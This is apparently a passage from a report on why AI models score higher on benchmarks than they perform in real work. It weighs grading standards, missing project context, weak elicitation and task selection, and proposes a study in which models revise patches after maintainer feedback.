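Of the possible explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work, different grading standards have the clearest evidence. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests graded, so differences in tasks or effort can't explain why the results differed. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers at firms send more code back, which suggests that firms face a similar problem.

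Models may write code that reviewers reject partly because some requirements are unstated, such as a project's conventions, which human contributors can discuss with the maintainers. Rewrites leave much less unstated, which may be one reason they have gone well. But Fable 5.1 drew its crowded chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style, so supplying the information isn't always enough.

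Missing context may also help explain the gap between benchmark scores and real work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial knew their projects far better than a model could. If that is why AI slowed them down, it should help more on newer and smaller projects. METR's second trial included more of these, yet the new developers saved less time than the returning ones. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the confidence intervals are wide and the selection problems serious. At Epoch, the models had about as much background as a new employee, and no more was needed to see that Astra's experiment had failed because of its own token limit.

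Weak elicitation may explain some of the remaining gap. METR expects that better prompts and harnesses could fix many of the quality problems its maintainers found. The stronger harness on the Remote Labor Index fits this view, but CAIS introduced it together with new models, so the published rates don't show how much the harness itself helped.

Task selection can make AI look better or worse than it is. Benchmark builders prefer self-contained tasks that are easy to grade, which suit current models. Epoch removed the chart task and the developers withheld tasks, both of which make AI look worse. Results can also differ widely between collections of professional work. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects and 16.4% on GDPx, although the two benchmarks also differ in their grading.

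Researchers could separate some of these causes by giving a model the maintainers' comments and letting it revise its patches. If one round of comments makes most patches acceptable, the model mainly lacked information or feedback, but if the same faults remain, it probably lacks the ability. METR suggests a related study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision.
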